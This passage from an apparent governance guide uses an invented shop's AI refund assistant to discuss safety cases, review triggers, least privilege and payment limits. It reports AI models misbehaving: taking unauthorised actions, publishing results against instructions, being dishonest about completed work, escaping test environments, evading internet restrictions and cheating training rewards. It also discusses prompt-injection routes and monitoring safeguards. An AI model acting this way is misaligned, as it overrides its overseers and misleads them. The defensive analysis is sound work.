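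GitHub's agents can report that they lack a tool, which makes such trials easier. If the shop removes a right that the agent needs, the owner should learn of it from the report sooner than from a customer's complaint. But each report is also a request for more access, and text from a stranger could prompt the agent to make one. The owner should check whether the job needs the tool before restoring it.

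The path count can help the shop decide what to remove first. Removing the buyer's permission to send mail would cut 7 of her assistant's 21 paths, including every path that leads directly outside. Removing any one source would cut only 3.

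## Which changes call for a new safety review

Taking away the buyer's permission to send mail makes her assistant safer, but next month somebody may connect a new tool, or the vendor may replace the model. The shop can't reconsider everything each time a setting changes, so it has to decide in advance which changes call for a new safety review. This is much easier if it has written down why it thought the assistant was safe.

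*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A review trigger is a change or event, named in advance, that requires the team to reassess that argument.

### How a safety case lapses

Safety cases often consist of claims, the evidence for them, and arguments that connect the two. One part of the shop's might look like this:

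```
claim      a misled assistant cannot send money
argument   every payment needs a credential that covers payments,
           and the assistant has none
evidence   its tool list and the scopes of its credentials,
           inspected on 3 March
```

In June the shop connects its payment service so the assistant can check whether a refund has arrived. The connector also includes a tool for issuing refunds, and its credential allows the assistant to use it. The claim is now false, although the 3 March inspection was accurate at the time and nobody has edited the safety case.

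Other decisions may have relied on that claim. Perhaps the shop tested the assistant only lightly against planted instructions, because the worst result would have been a bad draft. That was sensible in March, but in June the assistant can pay people and has still had only the same light testing.

A claim can also lose its support without becoming false. If the vendor replaces the model, last month's test results describe a model that the shop no longer uses. The new model may do just as well, but the shop doesn't know that yet.

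### The triggers proposed for DeepMind's safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company argued that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers didn't intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports on an outside review of the document. Six people spent a total of about four person-months on the review.

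They recommend that an AI safety case define, at a minimum, the conditions that reopen it. They give four examples:

- an update to the model
- a jump in capability that continuing tests detect
- a change in the scope of deployment
- new threat intelligence, such as news of an attack that worked elsewhere

The team also needs a process for updating its list of hazards based on what happens in use, including near misses. It should also state which model versions, settings and measured capabilities the safety case covers. DeepMind limited its case to "immediate successors" of the model within four months. Barrett and colleagues object that this limit is informal and not tied to anything measurable, and warn that even a good safety case "degrades silently" without a way to maintain it.

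They also couldn't tell whether "AI model" in DeepMind's case meant the language model alone or the model with its tools, memory and safeguards. If the description of a system doesn't mention tools, nobody can say whether a new tool changes the system and so calls for a new review.

Another of their concerns applies to almost any assistant. DeepMind's argument depended on the model being poor at things such as understanding its own situation and acting without being noticed. Some of the skills behind these, like planning, also make a model more useful, so the developer is trying to improve the same skills it relies on the model lacking. Barrett and colleagues therefore want the safety case to explain what observed behaviour would invalidate it. The shop has a milder version of this problem, because it wants an assistant that can settle complaints by itself while its safety case depends on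 the assistant being unable to.

The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the document to decide on a deployment or had published it as research, and they held it to the stricter standard. Their list of triggers comes from practice in industries such as aviation, rail and nuclear energy, and they haven't tested it on an AI system. The list also doesn't specify how large an increase in capability has to be to trigger a new review.

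### A safety case that keeps up with the system

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, explain why a fixed safety case suits an aircraft better than an AI model. Engineers build an aircraft's control system to a specification, so once they validate it, the safety argument mostly holds until the next design change. Developers discover some of a large AI model's abilities only after training. A company that builds on another company's model also can't freeze the configuration it assessed, because the vendor may change the model without notice.

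For systems that developers keep updating and redeploying, Lee and colleagues propose a versioned safety case with claims linked to live measurements. Software would import the results of risk assessments, tests and monitoring, and each new round of design or testing would update the case. A government body or an accredited outside party could check a version before approving it, and a registry would keep the approved versions so that auditors could trace changes.

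A small shop doesn't need a registry, but it can still link each claim to what it depends on, such as a model version, a tool list and a set of scopes. When one of these changes, software can detect it and mark the dependent claims as unsupported until someone has looked at them. Adding a payment tool would then reopen the claim about sending money but not the one about scripts in announcements.

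Automatic updates can mislead, though. Suppose the shop's safety case includes the result of a nightly test in which the gateway refuses every forbidden call. After the shop adds the payment tool, the result is still 100%, because nobody has added the new tool to the test. A person has to notice that the safety argument is out of date even though the test result is current.

### Five kinds of change at the shop

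The four triggers from the DeepMind review suit a company that develops models. For an assistant with few or no action rights, it helps to sort changes by what they do to the safety case:

| Change | Example at the shop | Claim that needs another look |
|---|---|---|
| New tools or rights | The payment connector includes a tool for issuing refunds | The assistant can't send money |
| A more capable model with the same rights | The vendor replaces the model behind the refund assistant | Planted instructions rarely affect its proposals |
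| New users or data | Customers can now chat with the assistant directly | Staff read every answer before a customer does |
| Less human review | A rule may now accept refunds of up to £50, instead of £20 | A person checks every refund over £20 |
| An incident | The assistant proposes a refund on a stranger's order, and staff reject it | The gateway refuses proposals outside the open case |

**New tools or rights.** This trigger should also cover a wider scope on an old credential, a new destination for the assistant's output, and tools that a vendor adds to an existing connector. It should cover changes to the executors too, because they hold the rights that the assistant lacks. Barrett and colleagues recall that in 2012 a faulty code deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In 2024 a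 faulty configuration update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Barrett and colleagues emphasise that access to a privileged pathway and the failure of ordinary controls were what mattered in both cases. An update to the refund executor is a similar change, even though the list of permissions stays the same.

A more capable model calls for a new safety review even if its permissions stay the same, because it may find uses for them that a weaker model never found. OpenAI treats greater capability as a reason for tighter controls. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI says it determined on 7 August that its Astra models might have a critical level of cyber capability. It then required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, while the rule for slightly weaker models covered only training and evaluations.

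A newer model can also behave worse than the one it replaces. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, about why the company withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. Compared with GPT-6 Astra, it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also tended to go ahead without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools when that might be unsafe. A shop that upgrades automatically could get such a model without changing any of its own settings. If the vendor allows it, the shop should stay on a fixed model version and upgrade only after replaying some old cases. Otherwise, it can run the same few test cases every morning and start a new safety review if the results shift.

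Giving the assistant new users or a new kind of data to read calls for a new safety review. When only staff use the assistant, a wrong or indiscreet answer reaches an employee first, but if customers can chat with it, strangers write the requests and read the replies directly. A review trigger based only on tools and scopes would miss both kinds of change. For example, a new kind of customer record may arrive through the same order system and credential.

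**Less human review.** Raising the limit for automatic refunds obviously reduces human review, and somebody has to edit a rule to do it. Review can also decline without a rule change. If one of the two people who check refunds leaves, the other has twice as many to read and may give each one half the attention. One objection Barrett and colleagues raised to DeepMind's case was that an AI system can produce more output than people can realistically review. The shop should therefore write this trigger as a number, such as more than 40 proposals a day for each reviewer, or reviewers missing more than one in ten planted errors.

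**Incidents.** The rejected refund in the table cost nothing, but the shop should count it as an incident because a check it relied on didn't work. thezvi criticises OpenAI's guidelines on a similar point, arguing that an attempt at misconduct should count as an incident even when something prevents it. Applying that literally would be too much for a shop whose gateway refuses a few odd calls every day. A workable rule might be to reopen the case when anything gets past a safeguard that was supposed to stop it, and to look at ordinary refusals only when they become more frequent. Incidents at other companies count too if the shop's assistant has the same weakness.

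### "Substantial modification" in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements, before they sell it or put it into use. Under Article 43(4), they must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification".

Article 3(23) defines that term as a change made after the system is on the market or in use, which the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it. For systems that continue to learn in use, Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation.

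These rules apply to the provider, usually the company that develops the system and offers it under its own name. But under Article 25, a customer becomes the provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system, or changes the purpose of an ordinary one so that it becomes high-risk. The shop's refund assistant is probably not high-risk. But if the shop started using it to rank job applicants, which the Act lists as a high-risk use, the shop would take on a provider's duties.

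The EU had planned to apply the high-risk requirements to listed uses such as recruitment from August 2026. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as machinery. Nobody has to repeat an assessment under these rules before the relevant date. For most listed uses, including recruitment, providers will assess their own systems, so a legally required reassessment won't necessarily involve an outside reviewer.

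The Act is a poor guide to when the shop should review its assistant again. Connecting a payment tool to the refund assistant would be the most dangerous change in the table above, but the assistant would still not be a high-risk system, so Article 43(4) wouldn't apply. However, the exemption for planned changes is worth copying. The shop could decide in its first review that the assistant may handle new product categories without a further review, as long as its tools, data sources and refund limits stay the same. The plan would need to be specific, because if the shop wrote that the assistant "may gain new capabilities as needed", any new capability would count as planned and need no further review.

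### Change control in chemical plants

Chemical plants have had formal review triggers for decades. The process safety standard of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), 29 CFR 1910.119, dates from 1992 and applies to sites with large quantities of dangerous chemicals. Employers must have written procedures for managing changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and operating procedures, and to facilities that affect a covered process. Before any such change, the procedures must address:

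1. the technical basis for the change
2. its effect on safety and health
3. any changes to operating procedures
4. how long the change will last
5. who has to authorise it

Employers must also inform and train the affected workers before restarting the process, and update their safety information if the change makes it outdated.

The only exception is a "replacement in kind", which OSHA defines as a replacement that satisfies the design specification. A worker can replace a worn valve without a review if the new one meets the same specification. If the new valve is made of a metal that the specification doesn't allow, the procedure applies even if the valve fits.

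A new access token with the same scopes is clearly a replacement in kind. A new model generally doesn't qualify, because no specification states how the old one behaved. Even if the new model accepts the same requests, returns answers in the same format and costs the same, it may behave differently.

The fourth item would have helped with the pilot credential that the shop's developer never replaced. OSHA doesn't exempt temporary changes, so a plant has to consider how long a temporary change will last before making it. The shop could require an end date before anyone connects a tool for a trial.

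In addition to procedures for planned changes, OSHA's standard requires employers to update and revalidate their analysis of a process's hazards at least every five years. If an incident caused a catastrophic release of chemicals, or could reasonably have done so, employers must also begin investigating it within 48 hours.

A chemical company's own staff or contractors install its valves, so someone is there to start the procedure. The comparison fails here because the shop's model vendor and courier can each change part of the assistant remotely, and the shop may find out weeks later. Five years is also far too long an interval for software that may change every month.

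### Internal access paused at OpenAI

During 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work to reassess safeguards. They were training and testing models, but a shop running an assistant has to decide the same things: what has changed, what to stop and when to start again.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work alone for long periods, which the company had given to a limited number of employees. The model took actions its users hadn't allowed. In one case it published results on a public website despite instructions to post them only internally. OpenAI's earlier tests hadn't revealed this behaviour, and the company paused access.

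OpenAI's existing controls mostly checked actions one at a time, blocking forbidden ones and asking the user about sensitive ones. This had worked with models that stopped when they hit an obstacle. A more persistent model could take steps that each looked acceptable but together led to a result nobody would have approved. The company therefore added a monitor that follows the whole sequence and can pause the session and alert the user. It also built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember instructions during long sessions, and made those sessions easier for users to inspect.

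Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed low in severity. It then resumed limited internal use and several weeks later reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards. These results are encouraging but hard to assess from outside, since OpenAI gives no counts. OpenAI had also designed the safeguards in response to the same failures, so they ought to do well on a replay.

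### Training slowed in August

OpenAI began its next reassessment because its agents had been involved in a security incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and because preliminary tests suggested that Astra might meet the "Critical" threshold for cyber capability in OpenAI's safety framework.

OpenAI paused the use of its frontier models in research systems where they could run code or use tools with internet access. It then restored a restricted way to run code and decided case by case which other work could resume. It also stopped reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. The company tightened isolation, removed some standing privileges and extended its monitoring. If the monitor reports a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity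 unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

In mid-August the largest run was still on hold, and many Astra workloads were waiting to move to the more secure systems. OpenAI let each part of the work resume once it met the new standard, instead of restarting everything on one date.

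### Evaluations and training environments at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) followed reports that Claude models had taken unauthorised actions on real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic disclosed three such incidents on 30 July, and the UK AI Security Institute reported another on 4 August. In all four, the models were running without their usual cyber safeguards so that testers could measure their abilities.

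Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, and briefly paused its own. For several weeks, it also paused the riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which it trains models. Nolan (2026) wrote in Fortune that Anthropic was the second of the leading AI labs to reveal such a pause.

The main new safeguard was a classifier that checks for unexpected internet access and attempts to escape a test environment. It blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its high-risk internal tests to stronger isolation, and asked outside testers to verify before every evaluation that the environment is closed. By the end of August, internal and external cyber evaluations were running again, along with most of the training. Some high-risk environments stayed paused, either until staff could review them by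 hand or until an updated classifier was ready.

Anthropic had done a different review in April, before any of this became public. Its developers were producing training environments faster than its systems could check them, and the company had found that some runs were accidentally training on the model's private reasoning. It froze changes to its production environments for about a month and required every repaired environment to be recertified before returning to training. Staff flagged over 10% of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating.

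### OpenAI's conditions for continuing to train

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September), OpenAI argues that structured safety documentation should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it doubts that AI developers can yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

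According to the interview that thezvi quotes, OpenAI had paused training on its most capable models the week before, after another incident in which an agent got around an internet restriction and queried a public chatbot. At about the same time, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, but that was a separate case.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes the guidelines. Someone outside the training team looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissent, which the team must answer. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody responds to a priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically. There must also be a plan to pause all affected runs as soon as someone discovers a problem that might invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw. OpenAI was still implementing these measures when it published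 them.

This last requirement specifies a consequence as well as a trigger for review, unlike the EU's definition and the DeepMind review's list. A team that finds a flaw only has to show that the argument for safety may no longer hold before stopping the system, not prove that the system is unsafe.

By November OpenAI had extended the idea beyond training. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before external release. The company also concluded that frontier models should have no live internet access during training. After the Hugging Face incident, it restructured its research systems to cut whole computing clusters off from the internet.

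### Planned reviews and reviews after incidents

A policy of reviewing safeguards after each incident can't trigger a review until someone notices the incident, which can take months. According to a letter from the office of Representative Casar, a member of the US Congress, the earliest of Anthropic's incidents happened in April and went undetected for about three months. The letter is sharply critical, but it takes these dates from Anthropic's reply. Anthropic started reviewing its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and confirms that the disclosure prompted its investigation.

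Planned reviews also missed problems. Anthropic admits that its checks before release did not reveal misalignment of this severity. It had spent the spring strengthening its defences, but later wrote that this work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by other organisations. In some cases, its automated monitors flagged flawed training environments, but human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms. OpenAI concluded from its own experience that no fixed set of tests can cover everything a model will do.

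There have also been successes. OpenAI's tests found the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra before the public could use it. Anthropic's April freeze removed some chances for a model to learn bad habits, perhaps a few dozen and perhaps thousands, since the company gives a percentage and no total. In August, a capability threshold that OpenAI had set in advance contributed to a pause, but the Hugging Face incident also played a part, so it is impossible to tell whether the threshold alone would have been enough. Nobody can count the incidents that planned reviews prevented, and companies mostly publish accounts of their safeguards after something has gone wrong, so the public record probably makes planned reviews look less useful than they are.

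A planned trigger also has to cover the right activity. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework sets out how the company meets Californian and EU rules. OpenAI applies the framework's risk process to released models, but only in some cases to internal ones. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, a brief secondary account, reports that the company must revise its safety reports if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk. It must also consider at least every six months whether the reports for its most capable models need updating. These triggers are sensible, and the one for new integrations is close to what the shop needs. But many of the incidents of 2026 happened during training and testing, before a model reached customers.

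Basing safety reviews on a model's capability requires a good way to measure that capability. According to InfoCom's Greek report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI has proposed that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a set threshold. It would base the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that laboratories can't easily compare their perplexity scores, and that the measure misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much better at using tools without crossing a threshold. For a company that uses models but doesn't develop them, it seems simpler to review every new version, starting with a short check.

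The shop needs planned triggers for the changes it makes itself, but it will learn of some other changes only through incidents. A regular review, perhaps every three months, would catch changes that nobody reported, such as a tool the courier added. The person who wants the new feature shouldn't decide that no trigger applies, since she has a reason to see every change as a replacement in kind.

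While the shop waits for a review, it can leave a new payment tool disconnected. If the vendor has already replaced the model, the shop can instead suspend the rule that accepts small refunds and send all those requests to staff. Staff will probably read them carefully for a few days, but not for three months, so the review also needs a deadline.

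## Carrying out the review before granting a new right

Suppose staff at the shop are tired of accepting small refunds and want the assistant to pay them itself. That would be a new action right, so it triggers a safety review, and somebody has to carry it out. (The shop and all its figures are invented. It now sells mostly in euros.)

A team could work through these steps:

1. Describe the new action and the worst it could do.
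2. Ask whether a narrower action would be enough.
3. List the claims in the safety case that would no longer hold.
4. Look for hazards those claims never covered, and map what the new action makes reachable in combination with existing permissions.
5. Set limits.
6. Test the limits, and rerun the tests behind any broken claim.
7. Release the action to a few users.
8. Write down what would make the team withdraw it.
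9. Name the person who decides.

The sequence combines practices from hazard analysis, access control and government guidance, and nobody seems to have tested it as a whole.

### The action and its worst outcome

The description should cover everything the tool can do, which is often more than staff plan to use it for. The shop's staff want the assistant to refund customers whose goods arrive broken, but the payment tool can refund any order without anyone's prior approval, up to €50 at a time and up to 400 times a day. Staff still handle larger refunds.

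The assistant would normally pay 30 refunds a day, averaging €40. The tool allows far more:

```
normal use              30 refunds × €40     =   €1,200 a day
what the tool allows    400 refunds × €50    =  €20,000 a day
two days unnoticed      2 × €20,000          =  €40,000
```

The two days are an estimate of how long staff would take to notice. If nobody looked at the refunds over a four-day holiday, the figure would be €80,000.

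Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) says in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that the risk of an agent's actions depends on their scope, whether they can be reversed, and how much the agent decides for itself. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026), which covers a warning from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), gives the example of an AI assistant that booked gym classes beyond the permitted timeframe. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't reverse that.

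Anyone reviewing "book a class" in advance would probably have worried about a wrong booking, not about a stranger losing her place. Similarly, if the shop's order system cancels the delivery of any refunded order, a misled assistant could stop other customers' parcels as well as lose the shop money.

### Whether a narrower action would do

Some banks have chosen a narrower right for their customers' AI agents. Mother Jones' *Banks are struggling to protect customers from their own AI agents* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Bank of America are restricting agents' access to accounts, and that many banks give certain AI tools read-only access. A customer who wants help understanding her spending loses little under that limit.

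The assistant can't issue refunds with read access alone, but the shop has other options. Staff could approve a list of refunds twice a day. The executor could hold each refund for a day so that staff can cancel it, or issue store credit instead, which the shop can cancel until the customer spends it.

The best option depends on why staff want the change. If refunds mostly pile up at weekends, the assistant may need the new right only then. Amazon Web Services (AWS) similarly warns in *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* against expanding an agent's permissions in response to access errors without checking whether it should have the access. According to Microsoft, this tends to happen when a team gives an agent a read-only role, later wants it to fix the problems it finds, and grants broader access than intended instead of redesigning the role.

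Suppose the shop considers all this and still wants immediate refunds, because customers with broken kettles post angry reviews while they wait.

### Claims to rewrite and tests to rerun

The shop next compares the new right with each claim in its safety case:

| Old claim | Effect of the new right | Rewritten claim | Tests to rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misled assistant can't send money | Now false | It can send at most €2,000 in any 24 hours, and only to cards that paid for an order | Attacks that try to cause refunds, and simultaneous refunds just below the cap |
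| A person checks every refund over €20 | Now false for refunds up to €50 | A person checks every refund over €50, and a random tenth of the rest | False refunds planted among those staff check |
| Light testing against planted instructions is enough, because the worst result is a bad draft | The reason no longer holds | The assistant has passed attacks by a tester who knows its rules | All prompt injection tests, with the payment tool connected to a test account |
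| The gateway refuses proposals outside the open case | Still true, but doesn't cover payments | The gateway refuses proposals and payments outside the open case | Attempts to refund other customers' orders |
| Only staff see the assistant's text | False if refunds carry a message | The executor writes the message on every refund | Attempts to put private data in a refund |

The last row is easy to miss. If the payment service lets the sender add a short message to a refund, and the assistant writes that message, the assistant has a new way to send text outside the shop.

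### Looking for hazards the old claims missed

The old claims cover only the dangers somebody had thought of before the assistant could make payments. A team can look for others using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method used in aviation and other high-risk industries. As *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) explains, the team names the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. It then draws a diagram of what controls what, and works out when each control action would be unsafe.

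Analysts usually ask four questions about each action. For a refund, the answers might be:

| Question | Example |
|---|---|
| What if the assistant doesn't pay when it should? | A customer with a broken kettle waits, then disputes the charge with her bank |
| What if it pays when it shouldn't? | It refunds a kettle that arrived intact |
| What if it pays too early, too late or in the wrong order? | It pays just before a colleague sends a replacement |
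| What if it stops too soon or continues too long? | It keeps paying queued refunds after staff have closed the cases |

The replacement example is typical of the problems STPA is designed to find. Either the refund or the replacement alone would have been a reasonable response to the complaint, but the shop lost money because nothing coordinated the two.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to an assistant that resolves calendar clashes and can list events, change them and send email. In the paper's example, a user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease that overlaps with a work meeting. The assistant moves the meeting and reveals the appointment in its email to her colleagues. There is no attacker, and every tool works as intended.

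To find such problems in advance, Doshi and colleagues list everyone affected, including the user's coworkers, and what each person values. The user values privacy, so one possible loss is a leak of private information. An email about a rescheduled meeting could cause such a leak, so they require these emails to contain only essential details. They then turn this requirement into a rule that software can enforce: no email may contain data that should be kept private from its recipient.

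Another of their rules requires an email to every attendee after each change. The policy checks described earlier could allow, refuse or escalate a call, but not require one. The shop could use such a rule to ensure that every refund produces exactly one confirmation to the customer.

Rules can also conflict, so the review should check the new rules against each other as well as against attacks. Doshi and colleagues suggest that a cautious developer could block all email once the assistant has listed the calendar. But the assistant presumably has to list the calendar to find the scheduling clash, so this would also block the emails that the other rule requires.

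Doshi and colleagues tested their approach by writing a formal model of the assistant and having software search every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. The search quickly found a leak in the model without the rules. It found none after the researchers added them, and the assistant could still reschedule a meeting and notify people. This is good evidence that the rules are logically sound, but the software to enforce them on a working assistant was planned and not yet built.

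Full STPA takes a lot of work, and *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) says this limits its use more than any lack of value does. The paper applies STPA to an AI tool that performs hazard analysis. It identifies hazards in the tool such as a model call that nobody logs and a report emailed while errors remain unresolved. These are ordinary hazards, and a small team could probably find similar ones by spending an afternoon on the four questions.

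### Mapping agents that can influence each other

Path counting shows what one assistant can carry from its sources to its destinations, but it misses routes that run through a second agent. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes a way to map these routes. "Least autonomy" extends least privilege by counting both an agent's own permissions and those of every agent it can influence.

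The team first describes the system:

- a tree of the company's resources, arranged by department
- a catalogue of the actions that agents may take on those resources
- labels for resources where secrecy or accuracy matters
- gates, which record which approvals unlock which resources
- the parts of the company that must stay separate
- the pairs of agents that can message each other, and the pairs allowed to influence each other
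- two thresholds, one for including an influence in the map and one for how far any agent's authority may extend

One agent can influence another if it writes something the other reads, or if the two can message each other. Parisel treats messaging as two-way even when one agent only gives the other tasks, because the reply could contain planted instructions.

The method then measures how far apart two actions are in the company:

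```
distance = sensitivity × 1 / 2^(2D + 1)
```

Here *D* is the depth of the lowest branch of the tree that contains both resources, counting the top as 0. Sensitivity ranges from 1 to 2, depending on the labels. The distance between two actions on the same resource is zero.

Suppose customer service and finance branch directly from the top of the shop's tree, and the relevant resources have a sensitivity of 1.75. The distance between two actions in different departments is then 1.75 × 1/2 = 0.875, while the distance between two actions on different resources in the same department is 1.75 × 1/8 ≈ 0.22.

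The shop has three agents:

| Agent | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| Mail assistant | Customers' mail | Case notes |
| Refund assistant | Case notes, orders, payment records | Refund proposals and, with the new right, payment records |
| Bookkeeping assistant | Payment records, supplier invoices | The accounts |

For agents linked by a shared resource, Parisel uses the greatest distance between anything the first agent writes and anything the second reads. The influence goes on the map if this distance reaches the first threshold, which the shop sets at 0.5.

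Before the change, the map has one influence. The mail assistant writes case notes, which the refund assistant reads, and the distance from case notes to payment records is 0.875. After the change, the refund assistant also writes to the payment records, which the bookkeeping assistant reads. The distance from refund proposals to payment records is also 0.875, so the map gains a second influence.

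Customers' mail is now connected to the accounts. Text that a stranger plants in a complaint could pass into a case note, then into the reason recorded with a refund, and then to the bookkeeping assistant. The staff who asked for faster refunds would have had little reason to think about bookkeeping.

The method produces this map and a report of violations. The report lists agents whose authority extends too far, influences that nobody authorised, and combinations of agents that Parisel calls collusion, even if no agent intends it. Suppose the shop adds an agent that examines photographs of damage and approves refunds. If the refund assistant can write the notes that the new agent reads, it can influence the approval of its own payments, and the report flags the pair.

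Most of the description stays the same between reviews, so when permissions change, the team only has to recalculate the distances, redraw the map and check it again.

However, the method handles the refund right badly. The refund assistant could already read the payment records, so its greatest distance was 0.875 before it could pay anyone and hasn't changed since. Parisel acknowledges that the distance doesn't distinguish reading a resource from deleting it. The labels don't cover financial loss either, so the results don't include the €40,000.

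Under this definition, when agents share a resource, only what the second agent *reads* counts towards the threshold. If the refund assistant could pay refunds but not read payment records, the greatest distance from the mail assistant's notes would be 0.22, so the map would omit the route from customers' mail to the shop's money. A shop with three agents can avoid this by setting the first threshold to zero, which includes every link.

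The map also leaves out timing, conditional approvals and the order of steps, so it can show a route that no real sequence of events would follow. Parisel illustrates the method with an invented company, so there is no evidence yet of how many real problems it finds or how many false alarms it raises. The method is best used to decide which connections to investigate before anyone switches on the new right.

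### Choosing the limits

The shop can reduce the worst loss without blocking ordinary refunds by setting a daily cap of €2,000:

```
normal use              €1,200 a day
cap                     €2,000 a day
two days unnoticed      2 × €2,000  =  €4,000
```

The cap allows 50 average refunds, compared with the usual 30. If a faulty batch of kettles pushes refunds over the cap, the executor should send the extra ones to staff. Otherwise an attacker who used up the cap would also stop honest customers from getting their money.

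The cap should apply to any 24-hour period rather than to each calendar day. A misled assistant that spends from noon on Monday until noon on Wednesday is active on three calendar days, so a calendar-day cap would let it spend €6,000 in 48 hours. A rolling 24-hour cap would limit its spending to €4,000.

The executor should keep the running total. AWS recommends a maximum that still applies if someone later edits an agent's permissions. The shop could get the same protection by asking its payment provider to enforce the cap too.

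A daily cap doesn't stop slow losses. A misled assistant could pay €700 in false refunds every day on top of the usual €1,200 without reaching the cap, and the shop would lose €21,000 in 30 days. Staff should therefore still check a random tenth of the small refunds.

Limits on purpose are useful as well as limits on amount. Surapani and colleagues describe an agent that may spend up to $1,500, but only on a flight to Tokyo on a particular date. The shop similarly wants its assistant to give refunds only for damaged or missing goods. But if the assistant chooses the reason for each refund, a misled assistant can choose "damaged". The rule should therefore depend on something the assistant can't write, such as the courier's record or a colleague's note that she has seen the photograph.

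### Testing attacks and honest work together

The shop should decide what counts as a pass before it sees the results. Its tests might look like this:

| Measure | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks stopped | 300 complaints with planted instructions | No refund breaks the rules |
| Honest work refused | A replay of last month's 900 genuine refunds | The rules refuse no more than 18 |
| User burden | The decisions each member of staff makes | No more than 10 a day |
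| Delay | The time from a completed request to payment | Under a minute for 95% of refunds |
| Usable logs | Someone outside the team traces five refunds using only the log | All five, within ten minutes each |

Surapani and colleagues write that studies almost always leave out how often a system refuses legitimate work. The shop should measure these refusals alongside attacks, with the same rules switched on for both.

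If none of 300 independent test attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. This limit applies only to attacks like those in the test, so some should come from a tester who knows the rules and keeps changing her approach.

Staff may stop reading what they approve, so the number of decisions doesn't capture the whole burden on them. IMDA recommends monitoring how often people override an agent and how long they take to respond. A staff member who approves every refund request within two seconds probably isn't checking the requests.

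Surapani and colleagues estimate that detailed policy checks may take tens to hundreds of milliseconds each. At 200 milliseconds each, 100 checks in a row would add 20 seconds, which hardly matters for a refund but would be annoying in a live chat. The shop's customers will probably wait much longer for staff than for the software.

A log of every tool call may not be enough to investigate an incident. Microsoft describes incidents in which the logs showed which tool an agent called, but not who authorised the action or whether it was within the intended scope. It recommends recording the agent's identity, role and scope, the action, the person it was acting for, and an identifier that links records across systems. For refunds, the shop should also record which email led to the payment. Including this information makes the log sensitive, so fewer people should be able to read it.

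Surapani and colleagues also offer a checklist of eight questions to answer before deployment, each with a test result, policy or log extract. They think most deployments would struggle with two of them. One is whether any authorisation depends on the model being truthful about its intentions, as the refund reason would have. The other is whether two permitted tools could together disclose more than the task requires.

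### Releasing the right to a few users

The shop can begin with a trial in which the assistant decides which refunds to pay, but staff still make the payments. At 30 refunds a day, two weeks would give 420 decisions to compare with the staff's. If the assistant makes a mistake in 1% of cases, the chance of seeing none in the trial is about 1.5%.

The shop could then let the assistant pay refunds for one member of staff, with about three a day and a cap of €200. Two weeks would cover only about 42 refunds, and the same 1% fault would have about a 66% chance of not appearing. The small live release is therefore better at limiting damage than at finding rare mistakes, but it can still reveal problems with real payments, such as refunds that fail or arrive twice.

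ASD and international partners (2026) recommend deploying agents incrementally and limiting them to low-risk tasks. Paying refunds isn't obviously low-risk, which is a good reason to keep the first release small. IMDA also recommends a gradual release with continuous monitoring, since nobody can anticipate every risk.

### Conditions for withdrawal

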